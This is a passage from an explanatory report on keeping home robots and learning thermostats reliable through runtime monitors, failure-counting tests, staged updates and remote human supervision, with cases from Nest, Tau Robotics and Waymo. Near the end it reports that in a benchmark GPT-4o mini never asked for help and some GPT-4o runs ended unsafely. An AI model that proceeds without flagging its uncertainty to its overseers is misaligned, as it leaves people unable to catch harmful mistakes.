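None of these monitors is reliable enough to protect people by itself. Seligmann and colleagues state that their monitor offers no formal safety guarantee and that a robot near people can't depend on it alone. Even a monitor that catches 90% of failures misses one in ten, so force limits and safety filters have to work whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

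### Appliances, vacuums and mowers

The physics of a room or an oven is much simpler than that of a crumpled shirt, so redundant sensors and plausibility checks can do most of the monitoring for an appliance without a trained network.

A thermostat with two temperature sensors can detect that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, it can use the middle reading. If the sensors show 19.1, 19.3 and 31.0 °C, the thermostat can use 19.3, report the third sensor as faulty and keep the heating running. The sensors should be in different places, because three on the same sunny wall would all read too high.

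A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. The house in the earlier cooling example needs 10 kilowatt-hours to warm by one degree, so an 8-kilowatt boiler can heat it by at most 0.8 °C an hour. If the temperature reading climbs 3 °C in ten minutes, the sun is probably shining on the sensor, or someone has put a lamp beside it. If an oven's meat probe reads 75 °C ten minutes after a cold chicken went in, the tip is probably in the air. If the heater has been on for ten minutes and the oven still reads cold, the element or the sensor has failed.

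Robot vacuums and mowers can use the same kind of check. If the wheels have turned enough to travel a metre but the laser distance to the wall ahead hasn't changed, the wheels are slipping or the machine is stuck on a rug. The software can back the machine up once, then stop it and send a message before the wheels damage the rug.

Checks on temperature alone won't catch a wrong target, such as the low one a thermostat sets when it mistakes a motionless resident for an absent one. A sensor on the front door can catch this mistake. If the house has only one exit and something has moved indoors since the door last opened, somebody must still be inside, so the thermostat can override its occupancy model and keep the house warm. But a pet can make an empty house look occupied, and an occupied house will look empty if a visitor leaves and the resident doesn't move afterwards. The first error wastes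 some heat, but the second could harm a frail resident, so the thermostat should wait several hours after the door closes before lowering the target.

Conformal calibration is possible for appliances too, but seasonal changes can violate its assumption that new data resemble the calibration data. An engineer might record how long a house takes to warm up on 50 October mornings and set an alarm for anything unusually slow. Because the house warms up much more slowly in a frost, the alarm would go off on almost every frosty morning, even when nothing was wrong. Comparing the warm-up time with a prediction that accounts for the outdoor temperature avoids most of these false alarms.

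## Watching for slow decline and updating the controller

A runtime monitor can catch a plate that is about to slip, but it is much less likely to reveal that a robot now drops three plates in twenty, up from one in twenty in March, because each drop looks like any other. Someone has to count failures over many tasks to find such a decline, and then work out whether the robot needs cleaning, a new part or a new model.

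### What changes over months

Over months, tendons and gripper pads wear out and cameras shift. If a knock turns the head camera by one degree, an object 70 cm away appears about 1.2 cm from its real position, enough to miss a cup handle. Heavy use speeds up the wear. *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robot maker Humanoid's account of training industrial robots around the clock, describes collisions and large forces as routine. Across the 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about every 35 hours per robot.

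Homes change too. The laundry shifts from T-shirts to thick sweaters in winter, and a cot may stand where the robot used to turn around. An aging resident who used to walk to the kitchen every hour may now sit for three hours at a time, which gives a thermostat's occupancy model less movement data.

Stored information goes out of date even if nothing in the robot wears out. Suppose a robot keeps a list of where things belong, and 1% of those places change each week. If nobody corrects the list, about 41% of it is wrong after a year. *Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this with a stale-memory error rate. Among failures in which the robot relied on its memory, this is the share in which the memory was outdated. The paper also outlines a 72-hour test in a mock flat. On the second day, testers move objects, change the lighting and block a route, and later they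 make one of the robot's previously welcome habits unwelcome. The test is still a proposal, and three days is too short to reveal much wear.

### A running sum of failures

Suppose a robot normally succeeds at 95% of its tasks, and its maker wants to detect a drop to 85%. At 20 tasks a day, failures would rise from one a day to three on average. An alarm that sounded after three failures in one day would be a nuisance, because it would go off about every two weeks even if the success rate were still 95%.

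A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from many days. After each task, the software adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 85% than at 95%:

- a failure adds ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10
- a success adds ln(0.85/0.95), or −0.11

The sum never falls below zero, so a year of good work can't offset a bad week that comes after it. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches 4. Ten successes in a row cancel one failure, but four failures within seven tasks set off the alarm even if the sum starts at zero.

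At a success rate of 85%, the sum grows by an average of 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.07 per task. It reaches 4 after roughly 57 tasks, about three days at 20 a day. The exact average is lower, about 49 tasks, because the floor at zero stops early successes from counting against later failures.

A healthy robot will still set off the alarm about once every 1,500 tasks, or every eleven weeks. That is tolerable in one household, but a fleet of 10,000 robots would produce about 130 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms nearly 60 times rarer but delays the detection of a real decline by about 57 more tasks, or three days. That extra delay is acceptable if the robot is folding towels badly, but not if it has started dropping knives.

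The test also depends on which failures the software counts. If a dirty lens keeps the robot from detecting its own failures, the sum stays low, so a person should check a sample of finished jobs. Five failed attempts at the same duvet should count as one failure. The normal rate must also stay fixed at 95%, because if the software recalculated it every week, a robot that got one percentage point worse each week would never look abnormal. If a household starts giving the robot harder jobs, its success rate can fall even though nothing is wrong with it. A nightly self-test, such as picking up the same block beside the charger, avoids that confusion.

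For heating and cooling, the software can add up excess energy use instead of failures. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that predicts a hotel's daily cooling energy from the weather, with a typical error of about 9% in its best test period. A dirty filter that raised consumption by 5% would be too small a change to detect from any single day. Suppose the software keeps a running total that never falls below zero, adds each day's percentage excess minus 2.5, and sounds an alarm when the total reaches 40. If the daily errors are independent, it would detect the filter after about two weeks and give a false alarm about every five months.

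### Pooling data across a fleet

Small declines take far longer to detect in one home. If the success rate falls from 95% to 94%, a CUSUM tuned to that change needs about 4,000 tasks to detect it, which takes one robot nearly seven months. A thousand robots do 20,000 tasks in a day. Their failures would rise from about 1,000 to 1,200 a day, while chance usually moves the count by only about 30. The maker could therefore see the decline the next morning.

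One robot with a failing gripper barely changes the average of a thousand robots, so the maker needs to track each robot as well as the fleet. Comparing the two helps to find the cause of a decline.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| One robot gets worse at everything | Dirt, wear or a shifted camera | Clean the lens, replace the pads, recalibrate |
| One robot gets worse in one room | Moved furniture | Rebuild the map |
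| Robots in one region get worse over several weeks | The season | Collect data in the new conditions |
| Every robot gets worse on the day of an update | The update | Restore the previous version |

Retraining a shared policy is a poor remedy for one robot's worn gripper pads. If the policy learns to squeeze harder to compensate, it might crush cups in other homes.

A season can also change just as an update goes out. Humanoid separates the effects of training from those of outside changes by running about 10% of attempts with an old, frozen policy. In one training run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so the training had not caused the improvement. A maker of home robots could leave a random tenth of its fleet on the old version for a few weeks. If those robots get worse too, the update is probably not to blame.

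### Learned heating and cooling in real buildings

Most research on learned heating control is done only in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies had applied reinforcement learning in a real building. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues found only 43 days of peer-reviewed tests in homes.

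The researchers also ran a month-long test in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Their learned controller set a heat pump's thermostat every hour and usually updated its model of the house once a day. They compared it with the ordinary thermostat, which was the baseline, and with model predictive control, in which engineers fit a model of the house in advance and software uses it to plan the next day's heating.

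| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18% | 21% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11% | 8% |

The learned controller's 21% saving has a 95% interval of 3% to 38%, so the test doesn't show that it saves more than predictive control. Much of the saving came from keeping the house colder. The occupants reported discomfort three times, first on the second day.

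A controller that keeps learning can also go wrong without an obvious failure. During the month, the controller's estimate of how much sunshine warms the house became negative, which would mean the sun cools it. The controller still worked reasonably well, and a fixed rule blocked any target below 17 °C. An alarm on room temperature alone could easily have missed the error, so the learned values need a plausibility check too.

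Failures of sensors and outside services interrupted the test five times, for about seven days in total. A lost command can do lasting damage to a controller that learns as it runs. If the log records that the thermostat was set to 20 °C when the command never arrived, the controller learns from a false record. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

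Continual learning has worked well for the easier task of prediction. Ali and colleagues replayed 18 months of hotel data through a small network that forecasts temperatures and adjusts its weights every five minutes. Its average error across all seasons was 0.38 °C for large air-handling units and 0.16 °C for the fan units in rooms, without separate retraining. The software limits how far one reading can move the weights, so a broken sensor can't ruin the model in a single update.

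### Learning from corrections and practice

If the policy itself is the problem, the maker has to retrain it, using recordings from homes that have consented. Labelling every situation the robot reached, as in DAgger, is slow. In a later version, human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over only when it is going wrong, and the maker trains the policy on those corrections.

Physical Intelligence combines corrections with the robot's own practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in _π*0.6_, argue that corrections fix large mistakes but aren't enough alone, because taking over disrupts the task, experts correct inconsistently, and corrections don't teach a robot to work faster. Their method, Recap, has three steps:

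1. The robot attempts the task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes take over.
2. A second network learns to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish. A motion counts as good if it brings success closer than the network expected.
3. The training program labels each recorded motion as good or bad and teaches the policy to produce either kind on request. In use, the software always requests good ones.

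This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them. But Recap labels every human correction as good, so the policy learns the wrong thing from a clumsy correction.

Practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures, compared with a version trained only on demonstrations. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. In a narrower experiment, Amin and colleagues trained the robot to stop folding a T-shirt with its collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

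Larger groups of robots accumulate practice faster. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to improve one shared policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%. The 96-robot project needed no new corrections after its initial training. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the failure, searched all the successful runs for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the robots had done there. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still had to judge every attempt and reset the scene, so the method and the result don't carry over directly to an unattended home.

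The strongest household result is in Sunday Robotics' *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), which reports that the company's robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it had never seen. Sunday retrains on failures that its robots make in-house and relies on the improvement carrying over to other homes. That carryover depends on earlier, broader training. Without that training, the model succeeded in 96% of trials in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. With all of it, both rates were 100% in 50 trials each. Sunday graded its own results and left socks and underwear out of the test. Even at 99.1%, a robot folding 20 garments a day would fail about once every five or six days.

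### How an update can break what worked

A neural network uses the same weights for different tasks, so changing them to improve towel folding can also change how the robot holds a glass. The robot may even get worse at first at the task engineers want to improve. When Amin and colleagues trained a robot to assemble boxes, its output per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

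Training can cause side effects in behaviour that nobody is monitoring. Humanoid rewarded its robots for actions that completed a task, and during long training runs an arm that wasn't involved slowly drifted out of position. Eventually the movements began to oscillate and training broke down. The company fixed this by penalising new action chunks that didn't continue smoothly from old ones. Training doesn't always damage other skills, though, and after another run in which the robot practised only picking, it could still do the rest of its job.

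A robot's average success rate can rise after an update even if the robot gets worse at one kind of job. Suppose 80% of a robot's jobs involve towels and 20% involve dishes. An update raises its success with towels from 90% to 97% and lowers its success with dishes from 95% to 85%. Overall success rises from 91% to 94.6%, but the robot fails with dishes three times as often.

Errors can also build up over repeated updates. Amin and colleagues therefore start each round from the same pretrained model and retrain it on all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the latest version. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoids in shops, uses the same approach.

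### The Nest update

A bad update affects every home that installs it, unlike a worn gripper, which affects only one. The best-known household example involves a learning thermostat, although the cause was an ordinary software bug. In December 2015, Nest sent out an update that could drain the thermostat's battery until it shut down. According to 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016), the bug affected all three generations of the device.

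Nothing seemed wrong for about two weeks, but during a cold spell in January, families began waking up in cold houses. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprinted New York Times column, describes a house set to 21 °C where a baby's room had fallen to 18 °C by 4 a.m.

eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016) reports that Nest sent out a repair over the internet and put the number of affected customers at a "small percentage". But a thermostat with a flat battery can't download a repair. Some owners had to take theirs off the wall, charge it with a USB cable and follow a nine-step procedure, which a frail resident in a cold house may be unable to do.

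### Testing and releasing an update

Before release, a maker can run regression tests, which repeat old tasks with the new version. Suppose the old version succeeds at each task 95% of the time, and the maker runs 100 trials per task and rejects the update if any task has ten or more failures. For each task, this test catches a fall to 85% about 94% of the time and raises a false alarm about 3% of the time when the success rate hasn't changed. With 50 tasks, at least one false alarm is likely, so the maker should repeat a failed test with fresh trials before rejecting the update. The tests should also include every serious mistake the robot has made before, such as putting a metal tin in the microwave.

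In shadow running, the new model receives live sensor readings, but the software records its commands without carrying them out. Ali and colleagues have run a learned valve controller this way on 104 cooling units in a hotel since September 2026. They found that the room fans were off 23% of the time, whereas the earlier data had shown them as always on. The controller's valve commands also tended to swing between extremes on those units. They learned this without making any guests uncomfortable, but shadow running can't show whether the controller would save energy or keep guests comfortable. It is even less informative for a robot arm. Once the new policy's commands differ from the hand's actual movements, the camera images no longer show the situation the policy would have had to handle next.

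A staged rollout tests the update on real tasks while limiting the number of homes at risk. If a fault appears once in 1,000 robot-days, a week-long trial with 100 robots has about a 50% chance of revealing it, and one with 1,000 robots is almost certain to. A delayed fault like Nest's could still get through. If the maker moved from 100 robots to 1,000 after a week, hundreds more homes would have the bug by the time the first battery died. The first stage should last several weeks, and the maker should monitor battery charge and motor temperature as well as completed tasks. The maker should also avoid replacing a heating controller in midwinter unless the old one is dangerous.

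Rollback means returning to the previous version. In the hotel system, an engineer can do this by copying back one file. The software also automatically returns a unit to shadow running if the controller misses its comfort limits too often. A home machine should keep the old version on board, along with a small program that can restore it without the internet. Rollback can't recharge a dead battery or repair damage already done, so the thermostat also needs a simple backup that works when its main software doesn't.

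### One tested model or learning in each home

A maker could avoid faults that hit every home at once by letting each machine learn separately. Each machine could then adapt to its own house, as the controller in Indiana did within a day or two. But 10,000 homes would soon have 10,000 different models. Testing every model on 50 tasks, with 100 trials of each task, would take 50 million trials, and a year without accidents in one home would provide little evidence about another. A model that keeps learning can also adapt to changes it should flag. If a resident gradually moves less, for example, the model may come to treat a motionless house as normal.

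For motions such as folding, the evidence now favours using one tested model in every home. Sunday's robot folded laundry in unfamiliar homes using the same weights in each, without training in any of them, although tasks with less training data may still need local practice. Other information varies too much between homes to be built into a shared model, such as which bowl is an heirloom or how fast the house loses heat.

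Ali and colleagues combine the two approaches. One shared network forecasts temperatures for each type of cooling unit, and each unit has eight numbers of its own. The shared weights also keep changing, which reduces comparability. A home robot could go further by keeping its weights fixed between tested updates and storing only its map and the household's preferences locally, with a date on each entry so that it can be rechecked when due. A thermostat could learn how much heat its house loses within set limits, such as 100 to 500 watts per degree. The maker can then test the thermostat at both ends of that range before selling it.

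## Supervising robots from a distance

Some robots will get stuck in people's homes however well their maker tests its updates. A remote operator can often fix the problem. The table lists the main forms of remote supervision, starting with the one that takes the most human effort. The last column is a rough guide.

| Form of supervision | What the person does | When the person looks | Robots per person |
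|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Supplies every movement | All the time | One |
| Watching and taking over | Follows the video and steers when the controller goes wrong | All the time | One or a few |
| Answering questions | Gives advice or picks an option | When the robot asks | Tens |
| Reviewing recordings | Checks finished jobs and investigates accidents | Afterwards | Hundreds, if a sample is enough |

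An operator who watches a robot live is responsible for noticing its mistakes. If the operator only answers the robot's questions, the robot has to detect its own failures, and those it doesn't detect go unreported. Reviewing recordings can't prevent the failures they show, but it can reveal ones the robot missed and provide corrections for the next round of training.

### Tau's cleaners in San Francisco

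Tau Robotics, whose robots lie down on command, began sending humanoids to clean San Francisco homes in July 2026. It charged $30 an hour, and each robot cost $50,000 to make, according to CBS News. In November, Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) gave the price as $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots, or $100 for a single visit. Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026) still gives it as $30 an hour, probably per robot.

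Tau's robot cleaning service is small. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that the company had eight humanoids and used most of them for development. By November, the service had completed a couple of hundred cleanings.

One trained operator controls each robot for the whole visit, using live video from cameras on its head and wrists. The operator decides when to steer the robot and when to let it do a task by itself. In the summer, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said that mostly humans told the robot where to vacuum. By November, co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said it could vacuum and mop without help. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot still copied a person's motions, which sensors relayed to it. 1X's NEO also "still needs help", according to the headline of *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*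 (Merritt, 2026).

Tau's operators can speak through the robot but can't hear the room, because the company has disabled the microphones. This protects privacy, but an operator won't hear someone shout "stop". PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau excludes some jobs, including any that involve ladders, medication or cash, and requires an adult to stay home for the full visit. That adult is in effect a second supervisor, and the only one who can hear what is happening in the home.

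Remote supervision also adds equipment that can fail. When a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Weinzierl said the robot stalled because heat had shut down the operator's equipment. A second visit went better, although the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping, which an operator who can't hear the room could easily miss.

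Koch wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning takes two robots one hour, with one operator per robot, Tau would need 50 operators working 40 hours a week. If one operator could supervise three robots, it would need about 17. Koch expects to phase operators out around 2028 or 2029, while the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks it will take another decade before robots can clean homes effectively. Publishing the number of operator takeovers per hour every few months would provide better evidence than either forecast.

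### How many robots one person can cover

The number of robots that one operator can supervise is called the fan-out. In the simplest model, a robot runs for a while, needs help, and then runs again. While the operator helps one robot, the others keep working, so

fan-out = running time between requests / handling time + 1.

The best robot in Tommoro Robotics' conveyor-belt test had a mean time between interventions of 137 seconds. If each intervention takes a minute, the fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) is 137/60 + 1, or about three. A robot that runs for eight hours and then needs five minutes of help has a fan-out of 480/5 + 1, or 97.

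Quicker help can raise the fan-out as much as a better robot can. Halving the handling time from five minutes to two and a half has the same effect as doubling the running time from eight hours to 16. Clearer video or a button for a common fix may therefore be a cheaper way to raise the fan-out than retraining the policy. The handling time must include everything the operator does, such as working out what has happened and checking that the robot is moving properly again.

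The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that each robot requests help just as the operator finishes with the last one. In practice, three robots may request help within a minute, followed by none for half an hour.

### Waiting for an operator

Suppose a company has 100 robots in homes. Each asks for help every two hours on average, and each request takes three minutes. The fan-out is 41 robots per operator, so three operators seem to be enough. The robots make 50 requests an hour, which take two and a half hours of operator time.

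The table gives waiting times calculated with the Erlang C formula, which engineers also use to staff call centres. The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times average about three minutes, with many short and a few long.

| Operators | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | About 4 minutes | 31% |
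| 4 | 63% | 32% | 38 seconds | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 9 seconds | 0.2% |

Adding a fourth operator cuts the mean wait by more than three minutes, and adding a fifth cuts it by another 29 seconds. With five operators, each is idle half the time, so someone is usually free.

Whether the wait matters depends on what the robot is doing. If a tap is running into a plugged 10-litre basin at 6 litres a minute, the basin overflows after 100 seconds. About half of the requests would wait longer than that with three operators, and about 3% with five. It would be better for the robot to turn off the tap before contacting an operator.

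Large operations need fewer operators per robot because random peaks in demand partly cancel out. If the company had 200 such robots, seven operators could keep the mean wait to about 29 seconds, while two separate teams of four would each average 38 seconds.

The calculation no longer holds if the requests have a common cause. For example, if all 100 robots restart at once after a power cut, unable to locate themselves, the last one waits nearly an hour for help, even with five operators.

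### What robotaxis show

Remote supervision can slow down when many robots ask for help at once, as it did for robotaxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out that day. The spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

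At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

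Some of the cars were also blocking each other. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Two cleaning robots could block each other in a narrow hallway in the same way. If each has its own operator, the operators need to talk to each other.

An internet outage or a faulty update could also make all of one maker's home robots request help at once. The maker can prepare by giving priority to robots that are holding something hot or blocking a doorway, and having the rest put down what they are holding and wait. It can also stagger restarts so that the robots don't all reconnect in the same minute.

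On ordinary days, Waymo needs far fewer people than Tau. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice.

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes this ratio of agents to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, and contrasts it with an older Chinese rule of roughly one operator for every three cars. The ratio does rule out remote driving, because seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. But that is enough time for ten short questions per ride, so the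 ratio can't show how often the cars request help.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American developers of driverless vehicles how often people help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that the rates keep changing and are misleading to compare without a standard measure. It has a point, since one company may count confirming a stop sign as a request for help and another may not. But that is a reason to agree on a common definition, not to withhold the rates, and the same applies to home robots.

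### What happens during the delay

A remote operator sees the room slightly late and needs time to react. Suppose the video is 0.3 seconds old and the operator takes one second to recognise a problem and press stop. A robot hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.3 metres in that time, and it travels further while the stop command reaches the robot and the arm brakes.

Most of this distance comes from the operator's reaction time. Halving the video delay shortens the distance by only 15 cm, whereas slowing the hand to 0.25 metres per second cuts it to about 33 cm. A remote operator therefore has a much better chance of stopping a slow robot in time, though tasks such as washing dishes also take longer.

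The assumed 0.3 seconds is realistic. In the companies' replies to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a maximum delay for giving advice. A longer delay is more tolerable when the vehicle being advised is stationary, because the scene usually changes less between the question and the answer.

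An operator can also be wrong. American crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, although all seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A machine requests help when it is uncertain, so it is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer. Speed limits and safety filters on a home robot should therefore apply to the operator's commands as well as the policy's.

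### Lapses of attention

Operators who watch a mostly reliable robot also tend to notice less over time. In the classic study, Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and had to report the rare steps that were twice the usual length. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that.

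The dial was duller to watch than a kitchen, but as in a kitchen, almost nothing the observers saw needed a response. This problem gets worse as robots improve. A robot that needs help every two minutes keeps its operator busy, while the operator of one that needs help once a day watches hours of uneventful video before having to act. An operator who watches several robots has more to do, but can look at only one at a time.

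Answering questions avoids much of this, because the request itself gets the operator's attention. Fatigue is still a problem. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) describes how the driverless-truck company Aurora manages it. The specialists who answer its trucks' requests work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week. They must leave their workstations during breaks, and the company limits phone use and irrelevant conversation at the desk. They also get training in managing fatigue and can report it without punishment. These rules are sensible, but 12 hours is a long shift for someone who may have to make a quick judgement at 4 a.m.

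Once the request arrives, the operator has to work out what is going on. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes 1 to 20 seconds long, then asked them to reconstruct the cars' positions and speeds. Their memory of the positions improved with longer clips until about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

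The time people need to take control also varies a lot. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Nobody seems to have published similar measurements for operators taking remote control of a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. That may be easier than taking over on a motorway because less is moving, or harder because every kitchen is different.

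In the ten seconds an operator might need to look around, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 5 metres. The robot should therefore stop in a stable position before it hands over control. It can also show the operator a replay of the last few seconds, with the object it was trying to grasp outlined. Orientation time also affects staffing because it lowers the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise. If a robot runs for half an hour between requests and each fix takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 91. Adding ten seconds to look around lowers it to 61.

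### Which harms a remote person can prevent

A remote operator can prevent harm only if they have time to notice the problem, understand it and act. The table compares an operator who watches continuously with one who waits for requests. Its answers are judgements based on the delays above.

| Possible harm | Time available | Operator watching | Operator answering requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid topples onto a toddler | About a second | No | No |
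| Arm swings into someone who has just walked in | Under a second | No | No |
| Robot puts a metal tin in the microwave | Several seconds | Usually | Only if the robot asks |
| Basin overflows | A minute or two | Usually | Often, if enough operators are free |
| Robot loads a wooden bowl for an overnight wash | Minutes | If the operator notices the wood | Only if the robot asks |
| Heating fails in a frail resident's house | Hours | Yes | Yes, if an alarm works |

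For the first two rows, protection has to come from the robot's own light body, low speed and fast safety filter. An operator can still help beforehand, for example by keeping the robot out of a room where a toddler is playing. Tau relies partly on this, since its technicians are supposed to keep people and robots from getting too close to each other.

Operators are most useful for problems that develop slowly and need common sense. An operator who sees a robot carrying a metal tin to the microwave knows at once that it shouldn't go in, and the robot can safely put it down. But an operator who only answers the robot's questions never sees the tin if the robot is confident that it is safe to microwave. That operator's usefulness depends on how well the robot recognises its own uncertainty.

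### How a robot decides to ask

The simplest rule is for a robot to ask for help whenever its model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, such as 80%. But a model can be 95% confident and wrong half the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that sets the threshold from data instead.

Suppose someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. KnowNo works as follows:

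1. A language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice list, such as picking up the plastic bowl or picking up the metal one. The software adds an option for "none of these".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

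With a threshold of 0.2, if the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, the method that also sets alarm thresholds for runtime monitors. Engineers collect practice requests with known right answers and record the probability the model gave each right answer. With 99 requests and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth lowest of these probabilities. The right answer stays on the list for at least 90% of new requests on average, provided the new requests resemble the practice ones.

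When a job has several steps, the engineers calibrate on whole jobs rather than on single steps, because errors compound. A robot that makes ten independent choices, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

The guarantee covers only the robot's choice of action, and it holds only if the person answers correctly. It doesn't cover failures in carrying out the action, such as a bowl slipping out of the gripper, or limit how often the robot asks for help. A weak model that spreads its probability evenly over every option can still meet the 90% target by asking about nearly everything.

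Later work has tried to make robots' questions more useful. Ramrakhya and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model in simulated homes to handle vague requests, such as fetching a cup when there are several. A language model generated the rewards, so the robot's model could learn by trial and error which questions led it to the right cup. The robot can ask in its own words instead of offering a fixed list, but the method lacks KnowNo's statistical guarantee.

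After asking for help, a robot still has to take the right action. GPT-4o asked for help in 88 runs of the fruit-cutting task in *ResponsibleRobotBench*, and at least eight of those runs didn't end with the job finished safely. GPT-4o mini never asked, so adding operators would have made no difference. A maker should therefore report the help rate and the safe success rate together. A high success rate is less impressive if a person answered a question in every run.

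### Asking too often or too rarely

If an operator's time costs $30 an hour and each question takes a minute, a question costs 50 cents. Ten questions a day come to $150 a month, a third of the $449 that Weave charges to rent Isaac 1. The robot also stands idle while it waits for an answer.

Frequent questions can overload the operators suddenly. In the earlier example, five operators handled 100 robots with a mean wait of 9 seconds. If each robot asked once an hour instead of once every two hours, the requests would take up all five operators' time, and the queue would keep growing. A small change to the software's threshold could cause this, so the maker should test any change on a few robots first and measure the help rate.

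A very strict target can have the same effect. With 99 practice requests and a 99% target, KnowNo's threshold is the lowest probability that the model gave to any right answer. If the model gave one right answer a probability of 1%, the robot would have to ask whenever two options had at least a 1% probability. More practice requests would make the threshold less dependent on a single odd case, but a robot whose model is often confidently wrong would still have to ask constantly.

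A robot that asks its operator too few questions usually saves money until something goes wrong. If a $40 bowl has a 10% chance of cracking in the dishwasher, guessing costs $4 on average, while asking costs $0.50. If the robot isn't sure which drawer a towel goes in, it should pick one. When someone could get hurt, the robot should stop even if the operator will probably let it continue, because money is a poor measure of injury.

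The robot can avoid many repeat questions by storing the answers. If it pays a remote operator 50 cents to answer a question about a wooden bowl and remembers that the bowl needs washing by hand, it doesn't have to ask again at later washes. But a remote operator can't tell which of two similar bowls is the heirloom, so the robot has to ask the household.

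## Giving the household control

Only the residents know details such as which bowl is an heirloom, but they can't watch the robot for most of the day. Suppose a couple spends nine hours a day at work and eight asleep. If they share a room with the robot for a third of the remaining seven hours, they can watch it for about 2 hours and 20 minutes, or about a tenth of the day. During that time they are probably busy with something else, such as cooking or helping with homework.

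A maker therefore has to design the controls for residents who are mostly somewhere else.

| Where the residents are | What they can notice | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same room | The robot reaching for the wrong thing | Shout or press a button | A stop that works at once |
| Elsewhere in the house | A crash or running water | Go and look | A spoken alert |
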